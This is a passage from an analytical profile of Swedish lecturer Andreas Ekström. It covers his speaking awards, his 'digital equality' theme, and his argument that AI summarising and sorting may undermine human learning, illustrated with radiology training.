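Ekström won Talarforum's breakthrough award for 2015, which is meant for promising new speakers who made their name in the past year. Talarforum seems to hand out each prize early in the following year, which would explain why A-Speakers dates the award to 2016. He had already been lecturing for at least five years by then. TED's release of his talk in November 2015 may have helped him win, but Talarforum gives no reason for its choice.

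He was nominated in the men's category for 2017, against the rapper Petter Askergren among others, and won a year later. According to Talarforum's list of past winners, Stefan Hyttfors also won the breakthrough prize (for 2012) before the men's prize (for 2014), as did Robert Karjel (for 2013 and 2016). Three of the four breakthrough winners from 2012 to 2015 went on to win the men's prize. This looks more like career progression within one bureau's market than a national search for the best speaker, but his win does show that Swedish customers liked him. Celebrity Speakers gives a guide fee of under £7,500.

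### Digital equality

Ekström describes his passion as "educating for digital equality". He wants people to share the wealth of the digital world "not only financially, but also in terms of knowledge and influence". In his TED biography, the last word is "power" instead of "influence". Sitra says he also wants "a re-democratization of the internet".

Digital equality is hard to oppose as a goal, partly because it doesn't specify who would have to give something up. A tax on technology companies, a breakup of Google and free courses for pensioners could all count as digital equality. Ekström's support for net neutrality and his wish that Google would share data with scientists are more specific, but both concern access and would do little to spread the money more evenly.

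His other lectures reflect his interest in what he calls the sociology of technology. In one, according to APB's *Andreas Ekström*, he discusses the trust people place in Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. In another, he asks whom a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid a crash, and where a good service turns into bad surveillance. The lecture summaries don't include his answers, and he says himself that he doesn't deliver "all the right answers".

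### Organic intelligence

The AI lecture dates from 2024 or earlier. That year, Karlstad University announced "Organic Intelligence" (OI) as his theme for the year. Gartner defines the term as "the sum of our lived experiences, knowledge, values, and collaborative abilities". His slogan is that the future depends on "the OI you hire", not "the AI you buy".

Gartner's definition comes from its page for a guest keynote in Spain. The page has a menu link and a note for guests to speak to their server about dietary needs, so he was booked to speak over a meal. The page doesn't give the year, but the most likely occasion is the symposium in Barcelona on November 10–13, 2025, for which Gartner expected more than 6,500 technology executives. A copy of the page from July 2026 already seems to have the menu link. Few organizers post a menu four months ahead, which suggests 2025 rather than 2026 but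 doesn't prove it.

The bureaus say he refuses to hand out action plans because they might be useless in six months. This is reasonable for a technology that changes so fast, but it is also convenient for a lecturer, since without a plan nobody can later check whether it worked. London Speaker Bureau nevertheless promises "tips and tricks for all leaders" in the same lecture, along with a personal account of life and death with and without technology.

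He explains his reasoning more clearly in *In Defense of Humanity*, a short article that was online by May 2025 at MENA Speakers, a bureau for the Middle East and North Africa. It gives his main conclusion so far: "AI helps us sort data. That does not mean that it helps us think." He sees a risk that AI will make people think less well. He describes learning as four steps: find a place with few distractions, read and accept that it takes time, take notes, and write a summary of what you have understood. AI is so good at collecting and sorting information that it can soon write the summary too. The user then has the summary without having done any of the steps.

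Ekström grants that YouTube Shorts can teach people which countries have no coast. He still distinguishes isolated facts from knowledge, but he now describes a different way of reaching knowledge. In 2015 he said people reached it by arguing with friends, coworkers and newspapers. In the article, he says they reach it alone, by reading and writing in silence. The two can go together, since people who have written down what they think have more to argue with. A chatbot threatens them differently, though, because it can take over the writing completely but can't stop anyone from arguing with a neighbor about the answer.

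Ekström uses radiology as an example. If AI picks out the difficult scans, experienced radiologists can spend more time on them, which he calls excellent. But he asks how the next generation will become really good if they can skip the monotonous work of looking at "all those healthy bodies".

It's a serious question, because an expert who has to spot what is abnormal needs to know how much normal bodies vary. A hospital could guard against the loss by having trainees read old scans of healthy patients with the AI switched off, and then showing them what happened to each patient, which a busy ward often can't do. The hospital would have to pay for hours that produce no diagnoses, so the problem is largely who pays for training. Ekström also assumes that the hard cases will stay with people. If AI became better at those too, patients would lose less from having weaker radiologists, and he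 would need another reason to preserve the skill, such as having someone who can tell when the machine is wrong.

He sums up with "What we gain in efficiency, we lose in learning." That is too strong even for his own example, since the experienced radiologist who sees more difficult cases presumably learns from them. He cites no research on how AI affects learning, and he softens the claim at the end by asking people to guard the principles of human learning "preferably with AI as help". If AI can help with that, it can sometimes help us think. The most sensible reading is that the order matters, because a student who writes a summary before asking an AI to criticize it does the work that a student who starts with the AI's summary skips.

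The article also exposes a problem with the slogan, because an employer can hire organic intelligence only if someone else has already let it develop through the kind of slow work that AI now removes. If every hospital hires experienced radiologists and none trains new ones, the supply runs out. "The OI you train" would be closer to his argument.

Searches found no column or interview from 2023 to 2026 in which Ekström says whether governments should regulate AI or whether he thinks it could cause a catastrophe. He may well have written about both in his column for Sydsvenskan, which keeps much of its material behind a paywall.
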